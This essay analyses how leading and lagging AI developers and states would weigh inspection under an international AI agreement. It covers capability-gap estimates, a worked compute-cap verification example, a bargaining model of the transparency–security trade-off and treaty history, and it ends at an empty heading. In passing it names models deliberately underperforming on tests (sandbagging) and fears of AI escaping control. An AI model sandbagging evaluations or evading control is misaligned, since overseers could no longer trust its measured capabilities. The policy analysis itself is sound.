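# Why the side ahead and the side behind in AI accept or refuse inspection

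## Who is ahead in AI, and what an inspector would learn

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them by running thousands of specialised chips for months. Many researchers fear that these systems could escape human control or make weapons of mass destruction easier to build. After a series of incidents in which AI behaved unpredictably, three American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) backed some form of slowdown. Neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems ready to follow them, according to *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek survey of the competition published in El Financiero.

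A party that slows down while its rival secretly carries on loses ground and gains very little safety. The parties to any limit on AI would therefore want verification, the whole process by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, likens the absence of verification to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can count on the other. Its precedent is the late Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles widened the range of deals governments could consider and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

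Unilateral monitoring, which uses satellites, spies and public sources, needs nobody's permission and can find a large data centre or a new power line. It is much worse at showing what the chips inside are calculating, so Harack and colleagues think it is of limited use for rules about computation. Inspection is verification that needs the cooperation of the inspected party, which has to open a site, hand over logs, accept sensors or let outsiders test a model.

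An inspector who gets that access learns whether the other side kept the rule (compliance information). The inspector also learns other things during the visit, such as how strong the other side's models are, how it trains them and what it is short of (collateral information). Political scientists call the tension between proving compliance and protecting collateral information the transparency–security trade-off. How much the collateral information matters depends on which side gives it away. The leader is the state or company whose AI is ahead on the measure under discussion, and the laggard is the one behind, however small the gap.

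### Ahead on which measure?

People usually compare each side's best model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch finds that American companies built every model at the frontier since 2023. On average, the best Chinese model performed roughly like an American model released seven months earlier, though the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch's estimate uses models released up to December 2025.

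Two later figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, so they don't update that estimate. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its learned parameters so that anyone can download and run it, while a closed model stays on the developer's own servers. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Both countries have both kinds of model. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are American open-weight models, and Alibaba sells its Qwen3-Max only as a service. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the open–closed gap would vanish, but the gap between the best American and the best Chinese developer would not change.

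The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the other figure in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The result compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Both open models are Chinese and the closed models are American, but AISI chose the two as candidates for the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks and did not test any closed Chinese model. It ran them on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks without active defenders, and it warns that the results do not support conclusions about other abilities. It also says that the finding does not predict whether open models will match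 the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The closest thing to a government measure of the gap between Chinese and American AI comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American agency. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months. Much of the difference comes from which tests each party ran. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, the scores were 44 and 78. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, which counts in its favour. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, nevertheless finds both CAISI's and Epoch's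 figures incomplete, because both evaluators run models in a simple standard setup and not in the working environments for which developers train them. By contrast, *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, presents data suggesting that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

How large the gap looks also depends on the unit. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3 percent. A gap of a few percent in score can still amount to months. On Epoch's index, where the top models scored a little under 160 that spring, an 8-point gap is only about 5 percent, and Epoch counts it as four months.

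The estimates have not settled since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for cyber abilities alone, a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter rules on renting American chips abroad and better defences against copying might stretch the Chinese lag to nine months. It gave scores of 65 for the leading public model and 47 for the leading Chinese one on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which had recently changed its method. How far behind a model looks also depends on the task. El Financiero describes Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July, as practically equal to Anthropic's best. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the British and American institutes jointly tested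 the model on hacking tasks, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models.

All of this concerns models that developers have released, or at least let outsiders test. An inspector would learn something new by seeing what a company is training now or holding back.

The gap in computing power is much larger. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, while the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The chip gap is therefore a poor guide to the model gap. Chinese developers have also relied on American chips, some of them rented in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the United States can restrict that access. DeepSeek is trying to reduce this dependence by moving to Huawei's processors.

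The evidence on who leads in deployment is mixed. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours. But Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, in large part because of price. When Businessweek had seven models build the same website for a fictional coffee shop, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 and Kimi K3 cost $11.91. Polsia, a San Francisco startup, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from Shanghai.

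Security is harder to score, but it directly affects how long a lead lasts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely on American releases. They follow by training on the outputs of American models, reusing techniques that American labs have already proved, picking up ideas in conversation, and possibly by theft. If the estimate is right, American developers lose about half of their potential lead in these ways, and an inspection could make some of them easier.

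So a party can lead on one measure and trail on another in the same week. Companies, like states, can be ahead and behind at once. In the November Artificial Analysis figures, OpenAI trailed Anthropic and led Moonshot, so it would have reason to view an inspector from Anthropic differently from one from Moonshot. No measure shows when a lead is big enough to relax. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

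### What an inspector can look at

An inspector might examine anything from power use to private research code. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the work into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. They propose several independent sources of evidence, including security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, power meters, whistleblowers and staff interviews. They most want to protect models, data and code. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 options, including more intrusive ones such as resident auditors, automated review of all research code, and records on request.

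The table sorts five kinds of object by what an inspector would learn from each. The order is a judgement about typical cases, and a clever design can change where an object falls.

| What the inspector examines | Compliance information | Capability level | Methods or weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Whether the chips are where the owner declared them, and how much computing they could do | A ceiling on the size of the next model | Site locations, suppliers, shortages |
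| Training logs and code | How large a run was, and whether it matches the declaration | An indirect estimate | The training recipe, the data, the experiments that failed |
| Model weights | Whether the model in use is the one that passed the tests | Everything, since the holder can test at leisure | The product itself, ready to copy |
| Evaluation results | Whether a model passed a required test or stayed under a limit | A direct reading | The fields in which the model fails |
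| Staff | Whether secret projects exist | Informal opinion | Research plans, internal disputes, people worth recruiting |

Chips are the easiest place to start because they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, and inspecting them reveals the least about methods. But inspecting chips is not enough to enforce some rules. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips to develop, which is too little hardware for any known method to detect reliably. To enforce a rule against certain kinds of research, inspectors would therefore need access to code, records and people, the rows of the table with the most sensitive entries on the right. Such access has precedents. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power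 plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff. But an AI researcher knows more secrets that a rival could use within a month than a power plant engineer does.

An inspector usually needs to know only that two copies of a model's weights are identical, and cryptography can establish that without revealing the weights.

### Checking one training run

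A cap on the computing used to train a model, which several researchers have worked through, shows most clearly how inspection would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a check in stages. Inspectors would first find the chips, then exclude sites too small to matter, and then confirm that the remaining sites did not host a training run above the cap.

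Take an invented example with round numbers. The agreement forbids training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer declares a run on 10,000 chips for 60 days, at a site with 20,000 chips, and the inspector has to account for the whole site over 90 days. Each chip can manage at most 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day. Real training gets only part of that, and the developer declares 40 percent. The declared run then comes to

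10,000 × 60 × 8.64 × 10^19 × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations,

which is about a fifth of the cap.

The inspector first visits the site, counts the chips and installs cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. The developer keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the inspector then repeats small pieces of the declared run on a separate computer that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. If they do, the inspector accepts the figure of 2.1 × 10^25.

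The site had 1.8 million chip-days in the period and the declared run used 600,000, which leaves 1.2 million for other work. At full speed, the chips could perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in that time, just over the cap. At 40 percent they could perform only 4.1 × 10^25. Whether a hidden violation was possible therefore depends on how close to full speed this developer can run its chips. If the hidden work trained the declared model further, an average of about 76 percent of full speed would be enough to break the cap. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency, which a competitor would also like to know, among the field's unsolved research problems.

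The developer can avoid the argument about efficiency by accounting for more of the spare chip-days. Suppose it proves that 500,000 of them went to answering customers' requests. Even at full speed, the other 700,000 could add only 6.0 × 10^25 operations to the declared run. The total would be 8.1 × 10^25, which is under the cap however efficiently its engineers used the chips.

By this point the inspector has learned much more than the answer to the question. The number of chips shows how large a model the developer could train next, and the serial numbers may show where it bought them, which is a problem for a company that relies on smuggled or rented hardware. The registry shows how the developer divides its chips between research, training and customers, and so whether it has too few for any of these. Proof of the work done for customers gives a fair idea of sales. To repeat parts of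 the training run, a person or machine has to handle the code and data, which contain the training method. An inspector who visits the site also learns where it is and how well it is guarded.

Scher and Thiergart consider this check difficult overall, and call a computer that both sides trust "a tall order". A developer could also spread a forbidden run over many small sites, perhaps of 5,000 chips each, so finding no violation at one large data centre would not show that the developer had complied. Inspectors would have to visit more sites, and would collect more information unrelated to the check as a result.

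### Checking a rule and measuring a rival

The inspector in the example can tell fairly well whether the run stayed under the cap, but gets only a rough idea of how capable the model is. Better algorithms get more out of the same computing, and the contrast between China's chips and its models suggests how much capability can differ from what computing alone would predict. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that, for safety, showing a run stayed under some number of operations does not show that the number was the right one.

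CAISI's test of DeepSeek is the reverse case. Because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the agency could run them on rented cloud chips and measure the model's abilities in detail without an inspection. But the test could not have shown whether DeepSeek had followed a rule about how it trained the model, had one existed. A laggard that publishes its best weights has already revealed much about its capabilities, so an inspector would learn less about them than about those of a leader with closed models, especially models the leader has not released.

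The incentives also depend on what is being inspected. If an inspection checks whether a party kept a rule, a party that did wants the inspector to see enough to confirm it and no more. Ideally, the inspector wants the same. If an inspection measures how strong a model is, even a party with nothing to hide has reasons to skew the result, in a direction that depends on the audience. A company looking for customers wants high scores, and DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks did not hurt it. A company whose model would trigger restrictions above a certain score wants a lower one. Harack and colleagues list deliberate underperformance on tests, known as sandbagging, among the open problems in evaluating models. A state that tests its rival's model is not neutral either, since it gains from every extra detail, whether or not any agreement requires it.

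The distinction between compliance information and capability information disappears when the rule is itself about capability. An agreement might require developers to show, before a wide release, that a model gives little help with weapons of mass destruction. Or it might treat an unexplained jump in test scores as a sign of forbidden research, which is one of Scher's 28 mechanisms. An inspector who reports only that a score fell below the limit reveals much less than one who reports the score. Scher suggests that automated code reviewers could work the same way, reporting only their findings about compliance. Both approaches still require trust in the inspector or software that sees the full results.

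## The trade-off between assurance and exposure

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this explanation is incomplete, because a state that is keeping its word can prove it by letting the other side inspect. They think states seldom do this because of the transparency–security trade-off, and they model two bargaining states to work out when the trade-off makes a deal impossible.

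### The model

One state, A, does the monitoring, and the other, B, might arm. They are dividing something both want, such as territory or influence, with a total value of 1. In each period, A either offers B a share or starts a conflict, which ends the game. "Conflict" means any costly response to B's arming, from an invasion to sanctions or an arms race. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to spend money on arming. An attempt may fail, and B can then try again. If an attempt succeeds, both states find out at once, and B can demand a larger share from then on.

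A may also learn about an attempt that failed. The chance is low while B is closed, because A has only its satellites and spies, and higher while B is open. A never gets a false alarm. But if conflict breaks out while B is open, A does better and B does worse than if B had stayed closed, because A can use what its inspectors saw.

Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either puts up with it or resorts to conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A already takes for granted. So refusing inspection is poor evidence that a party has broken a rule.

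In a deal, B promises not to arm and A gives B a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the larger share stops. Two requirements then limit how open B can be:

- **The transparency requirement** sets a minimum. A must be likely enough to detect arming that B does better by complying. The faster B could arm, and the more it would gain, the higher this minimum is.
- **The security requirement** sets a maximum. Inspectors must not learn so much that A would rather start a conflict than go on rewarding B. B has a way out too, since it can expel the inspectors and arm openly, and the deal has to be worth more to B than that.

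Under Corollary 1, a deal in which B stays closed is possible if and only if A's unilateral monitoring is good enough relative to B's temptation to cheat.

Corollary 2 covers the case in which inspectors learn nothing that would help A in a conflict. A deal is then always possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat. Suppose B could quickly build a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of a violation immediately, and its response would take no longer than it would have without a deal. The deal therefore doesn't weaken A, and while it lasts both sides save the cost of arming and of responding to it. The monitoring doesn't have to be perfect, because B is better off under the deal and would lose that benefit if caught cheating.

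Under Corollary 3, when unilateral monitoring is not good enough, a deal with inspections is possible if and only if some level of openness gives enough assurance without too much exposure. If the minimum openness needed for assurance is above the maximum that keeps exposure acceptable, there is no deal, even though both sides would gain from one.

### An example with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and none of them come from Coe and Vaynman.

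| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight on next period's value, compared with this period's | 0.9 |
| Total value to divide over all periods | 10 |
| Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.2 |
| Value of conflict to A, with B closed | 5 |
| Value of conflict to B, with B closed | 3 |
| Value to B once it has armed | 8 |
| Chance that A detects a failed attempt, with B closed | 0.1 |

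Without a deal, A chooses conflict, because conflict gives it 5 and it could expect only about 4.86 from tolerating B's arming. Conflict destroys 2 of the 10 units. A deal would save them, and A can use that surplus to reward B for complying.

While B is closed, it compares what it expects to gain from one attempt to arm with what it expects to lose if A finds out:

gain: 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.80

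loss: 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) × 2 ≈ 0.50

The bracketed term in the loss is the chance that A finds out, either because the attempt succeeds and becomes public or because it fails and A detects it. B's gain from cheating is larger than the loss, so B would cheat and a closed deal is impossible. If inspectors learned nothing else useful, raising the chance of detection to about 0.31 would be enough to deter B.

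Now suppose that inspectors do learn something else, and that access moves value from B to A one for one. For each unit of added detection, A gains 2 units of conflict value and B loses 2. At a detection chance of 0.5, which is 0.4 above the closed level, conflict is worth 5.8 to A and 2.2 to B. B's comparison becomes:

gain: 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 2.2) − 0.1 ≈ 0.94

loss: 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) × 2 = 1.08

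B complies, so this level meets the transparency requirement. The security requirement depends on the total that the two sides could get by breaking the deal. Conflict in the next period is worth 0.9 × 5.8 = 5.22 to A. Expelling the inspectors and arming openly is worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3) − 0.1 = 3.5 to B. Adding the 1 that they divide in the current period gives 9.72, which is less than 10, so there is enough value to make both sides prefer the deal.

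Repeating this for other levels of openness shows that a deal is possible when the chance of detection is between about 0.37 and 0.66. Below 0.37, B would cheat, and above 0.66, A would exploit what it had learned.

If A gains 8 instead of 2, no deal exists. The security requirement fails above a detection chance of 0.24, and the transparency requirement fails at every detection chance. More access makes cheating riskier for B, but it also improves A's position in a conflict so much that A can no longer credibly promise B a large enough reward. With the other numbers unchanged, no deal exists once A's gain exceeds about 3.2.

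### The leader under inspection

In the AI version of this model, B's arming is a secret training run that breaks an agreement, and conflict is an unrestrained race. In the first case, B is the leader and a laggard wants to inspect it.

The leader is more likely to succeed if it cheats, since it already has the staff, the chips and the newest methods. Coe and Vaynman likewise argue that a state more proficient in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring. If the chance of success in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and A's gain from access stays at 2, A needs a detection chance of at least 0.91 to deter B, but B is safe only up to 0.41. The minimum rises because cheating is more tempting, and the maximum falls because expelling the inspectors and arming openly is also more attractive.

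The prize may also be larger. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. Suppose success is worth 9.5 of the 10 units to B instead of 8, and the chance of success is again 0.2. The minimum is then 0.62 and the maximum 0.51, so there is no deal. If inspectors could detect violations without learning anything else, a detection chance of 0.49 would be enough, so with these numbers a near-monopoly prevents agreement only when inspection also exposes the leader.

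The biggest difference is probably that a laggard that sees the leader's training method can use it in its own next model, which directly improves its position in a race. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer in a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites and play no part in national security. That may hold for a nuclear reactor, but it applies poorly to AI because the most important secrets are inside the civilian firms.

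An open society does help in another way, because outsiders can learn more about it without inspections. If the leader is American, journalists, investors and electricity suppliers know something about its large data centres. In the first version of the example, a laggard whose unilateral monitoring reached 0.31 would not need inspectors.

### The laggard under inspection

When B is the laggard, its lower chance of success can make the leader, A, less interested in a deal. If B's chance in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.1, A prefers tolerating B's arming to conflict, because B will probably fail for a long time. The surplus from a deal shrinks from 2 to about 0.53, which is only the cost of the arming that B would no longer pay for. With so little to reward B, A needs a detection chance of at least 0.65, and B is safe up to 0.79. Deals are still possible, but only with more intrusive inspections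 than before. Scher and Thiergart make a similar point outside the model, noting that an international agreement may not be necessary if strong export controls on chips and strong security around model weights preserve the American lead.

The laggard could still be strongly tempted to cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and in the hardware to run them, and that its advantage lies in slowing everyone else while it speeds up. This is an advocate's reading of Chinese motives, not evidence of a plan to cheat. In the model's terms, it is a claim that B would gain a lot from cheating successfully. That gain matters only if China could cheat undetected, which its closed political system makes more plausible, since outsiders would see less without inspections.

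Inspectors could also learn different things from each side. A leader has little use for methods worse than its own, but it could use a list of the laggard's sites, chip suppliers and shortages to tighten export controls or plan sabotage. A visit to a secretive state is also likely to reveal more that has nothing to do with AI than the same visit to an open one. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s largely because it feared for the survival of its regime.

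In 1951 the CIA tried to estimate which side would gain more from mutual inspections. It found that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, where Soviet intelligence was limited. The United States would gain relatively more on general matters, such as economic conditions and the quality of weapons, because Soviet society was so closed. The overall conclusions were mixed. A comparison of American and Chinese AI would probably be mixed too, because the Americans would have more to lose from revealing their methods and the Chinese from revealing everything that surrounds their methods.

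### When both sides could cheat

In the basic model only B can arm, but an AI agreement would restrict both sides. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case in the appendix, where each state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to arm. Each has its own cost of arming, chance of success and chance of getting caught.

The main results still hold. If both sides' unilateral monitoring is good enough, a deal without inspections is possible. If inspections reveal nothing useful beyond whether a side is complying, some pair of inspection levels will always support a deal, and neither level has to be perfect. A deal with inspections exists if the trade-off is mild enough for both sides, but no deal exists if it is too severe for either side.

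The requirements are stricter when both sides can cheat, because the same surplus has to deter both. Suppose that A in the original example can also arm, at the same cost and with the same chance of success, and that arming would raise its value from 5 to 8. Without inspections, each side would need about a 0.61 chance of detecting the other's cheating, compared with 0.31 when only B could cheat. The two chances need not be equal. If A had a 0.9 chance of detecting B's cheating, B would need only about a 0.34 chance of detecting A's.

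A leader and a laggard don't have to accept identical inspections. The side that is easier to watch from outside, or has less to gain by cheating, could accept fewer. Negotiators might find this arrangement hard to defend at home, a problem the model does not cover.

### Agreements that needed no inspectors

Corollary 1 predicts that rivals can limit whatever they can already see. In Washington in February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan agreed to limit their largest warships, in a treaty whose stated aims include reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The London treaty of 1930 went further and barred the parties from starting replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, with an exception for France and Italy (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, 1930).

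Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and American officials thought such ships "easy to count and difficult to hide". Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty expected to notice a large one. In the model's terms, arming was slow and the chance of detection was high even with B closed.

The same powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Checking such limits would have required inspections, which Britain refused for fear of exposing how weak its defences were. The naval limits, which easy detection had made possible, held until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan turned away from them for political reasons.

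The Cold War offers a closer comparison, because the superpowers failed and then succeeded on nearly the same subject. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials privately disliked them too, because Soviet visitors might learn about the design of American warheads, yet they saw no other way to check compliance. SALT I, which the two countries signed in 1972, contained limits on missile launchers and no inspections. (Coe and Vaynman's appendix dates it to 1979, the year of SALT II.)

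Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that reconnaissance satellites had improved. The satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives a different explanation. According to the paper, American satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities, so nobody could tell a weapon from a space programme. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened silos and launching much larger space rockets from well-known sites, and American intelligence easily distinguished the two in a 1971 estimate.

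Coe and Vaynman mention a third possible explanation only in a footnote. In 1964 the Soviet Union had fewer weapons, and a freeze would have made that inferiority permanent. By the time of SALT I the two sides were close to parity. All three explanations could be true, and one pair of negotiations isn't enough to determine how much each mattered. The third matters for AI because a laggard may reject a freeze even if checking it has no drawbacks.

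AI agreements could likewise limit what outsiders can see. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article on emerging technology and arms control, explains that a satellite can photograph the same base whether or not a treaty exists, so using its pictures to check the treaty exposes nothing new.

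But data centres are a worse proxy for AI than silos are for missiles. The number of silos gives a fairly good idea of how many missiles are ready to fire, while the number of data centres gives at best an idea of computing power, which is a poor guide to how good the models are.

### Technology with many uses

Vaynman and Volpe explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost any military technology has civilian uses, so they compare technologies on two more precise properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how much else an inspector would see.

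They classified 24 weapons technologies on both dimensions and examined 29 episodes, including periods in which a technology changed category. Their prediction for each combination was:

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Deals that avoid or restrict inspections, as with warships |
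| **Hard to distinguish** | Deals with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear fuel | A "dead zone" with almost no deals, as with cyber weapons |

The nuclear case shows that intrusive inspection is possible when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell what it is doing. States accepted inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 partly because a visitor to a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries.

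The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence is thin in places. Only five cases are in the dead zone and only two are in the most favourable category, both from Cold War space and missile programmes. Vaynman and Volpe also classified each technology themselves. They do not claim that technology determines the outcome, and they accept that politics and the balance of power matter too.

They put AI in the dead zone and predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside because the difference is in the code, and states will refuse to let inspectors see that code because AI will be part of so many products and weapons.

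How far this applies depends on the rule. Vaynman and Volpe were thinking of limits on military uses. A cap on all large training runs would not require separating military models from civilian ones. Inspectors would have to distinguish large training runs from everything else a data centre does, which is still difficult, but they could start with a limited number of large sites, as nuclear inspectors do. The integration problem would remain, because the same buildings serve customers and contain the company's most valuable secrets. I therefore expect a cap on training to be somewhat easier to inspect than a ban on military AI, and much harder than a limit on battleships.

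AMC Insights (2026) offers some support for modest designs. It finds that verification in past arms control rose only partly with the danger of the weapon. For AI, it considers adding compliance mechanisms, such as monitoring requirements, more feasible than making inspections more intrusive. In the model, this would help if the extra mechanisms raised the chance of detection without giving A much else.

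Another way around the problem, Vaynman and Volpe suggest, is to regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other states can often observe an action without inspecting the system behind it. But they can then respond only after the damage is done, which would help little if the danger is a system that escapes its developer's control.

### What everyone knows in the model

Coe and Vaynman assume that a successful attempt to arm becomes public at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. This may not hold for AI, since a developer might keep a powerful model to itself and use it to speed up its research. B could then keep collecting its reward after succeeding, so A would need better monitoring than it does in their model.

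The more important assumption is that B's decision to arm is the only secret. Both sides know how strong the other is, so neither can bluff about its strength. They also know how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much A would gain from access. Coe and Vaynman also assume that inspections never reveal anything that helps B, reasoning that B would already have published any fact that made it look stronger.

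In the model, each side already knows the other's strength, an assumption that fits the paper's own British case badly. According to the Admiralty, Britain's low stocks were tolerable only while other countries did not know about them. In AI, each side is guessing about the other's unreleased models, so an inspection could change what A believes about B's strength as well as what A can do about it.

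## The leader's fear of giving away its advantage

A leader that means to keep its promises can still have reasons to turn inspectors away. Set out in steps, its reasoning is:

1. The lead is valuable, and it will last if the leader protects it.
2. Inspectors would learn some of what produced the lead.
3. The laggard could use what the inspectors learned to catch up.
4. Knowing whether the laggard is complying is worth less to the leader than the advantage it would lose.

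The leader should refuse inspection if all four are true, but the case for refusing is much weaker if any one is false. A leader whose lead will vanish within the year has little to protect, and revealing a secret that a rival cannot use does it little harm.

### Whether the lead will last

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement between the United States and China that puts no cap on training. Each country must declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let monitors follow it. Both keep building, and each gets some warning of what the other is about to do.

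Daley thinks both governments could want to warn each other of AI advances if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if scrambling to respond to a surprise would be worse than giving up secrecy. But a large enough lead might bring a lasting and decisive advantage. The side behind would then welcome the warning, but the leader would have no incentive to give it.

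In that case, the warning itself harms the leader. A monitor who reports only that a very large training run starts on Monday gives the laggard time to react, so better protection of secrets would not change the leader's mind. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves more room for agreement, because the monitoring side can pay the other for its restraint. But a leader that expected to win everything would want an enormous payment, and it is hard to see what a laggard could offer.

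Much therefore depends on whether the leader believes its lead will last, and Daley doesn't claim to know whether it will. Leads in AI have been short so far. Epoch estimates that American models have been ahead of Chinese ones by about seven months on average. The argument for a lasting lead is that a developer with a strong enough model could use it to speed up its own research, and the gap would then keep widening. Past gaps can't refute this, since the argument is that future gaps will be different.

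A leader's belief about whether its lead will last can also change during an agreement. A government that accepts monitors when it doubts its lead will last may expel them once it thinks a decisive advantage is close. Companies could behave the same way. A developer that expects competitors to match its new model within months loses little by announcing the training run, but it would lose much more if it expected to pull away for good.

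### What leaks, and how soon a rival can use it

A copy of the leader's model weights would help a rival fastest. With enough chips, the rival could run the model the same day and use any abilities the developer had kept from the public. But the copy doesn't come with the code and data that produced it, and it becomes outdated once the leader trains something better. Inspectors also don't need to take the weights away, because they can use cryptography to confirm that two copies match.

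The more realistic danger is that an inspection would help a thief. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security systems and the vulnerabilities of its hardware.

A leaked training method takes longer to help a rival, but the benefit lasts longer. The rival has to write the code, try the method on small models and wait for its next big training run, which probably takes months. After that, the method can improve every model the rival trains. Testing it may take few chips, since many innovations need only a handful to develop, as Scher notes. A method that saves computing is also most useful to whoever has the fewest chips, although some methods help only at a scale that the side behind can't reach.

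Some inspections don't expose methods. Bucknall and colleagues think that developing ways to attest how much computing a run used would probably not advance AI capabilities, and that the parties can often limit verification to claims both already know. They see an exception in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, because it could uncover properties the developer hadn't noticed.

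The least a rival can learn is that something is possible. The rival then knows where to invest but still has to do all the work. Leaders usually reveal this themselves by releasing and advertising their models, so an inspection reveals it only when the model is unreleased. Even the narrowest inspection of an unreleased model may do so. If a monitor reports that a developer has to stop because its model passed a limit on some ability, everyone learns that the ability is within reach. The Soviet Union learned in August 1945 that an atomic bomb worked and tested its own four years later, but it also had spies inside the American project, so we can't tell from this case how much that knowledge alone helped.

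These speeds are inferences from how developers train models. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much Chinese developers gain by following American releases combines copied outputs, reused methods and possible theft, so it doesn't show which saves the most time.

Reports that don't describe a laboratory's methods can still, taken together, give a rival useful information. According to Daley, a series of summary reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could compare the reports with data on power use, hiring and publications, and keep them to analyse later with better tools. This wouldn't help the rival build a model, but it might learn when the leader's next model was due and how quickly the leader could respond to a race.

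### The CIA's estimate of 1951

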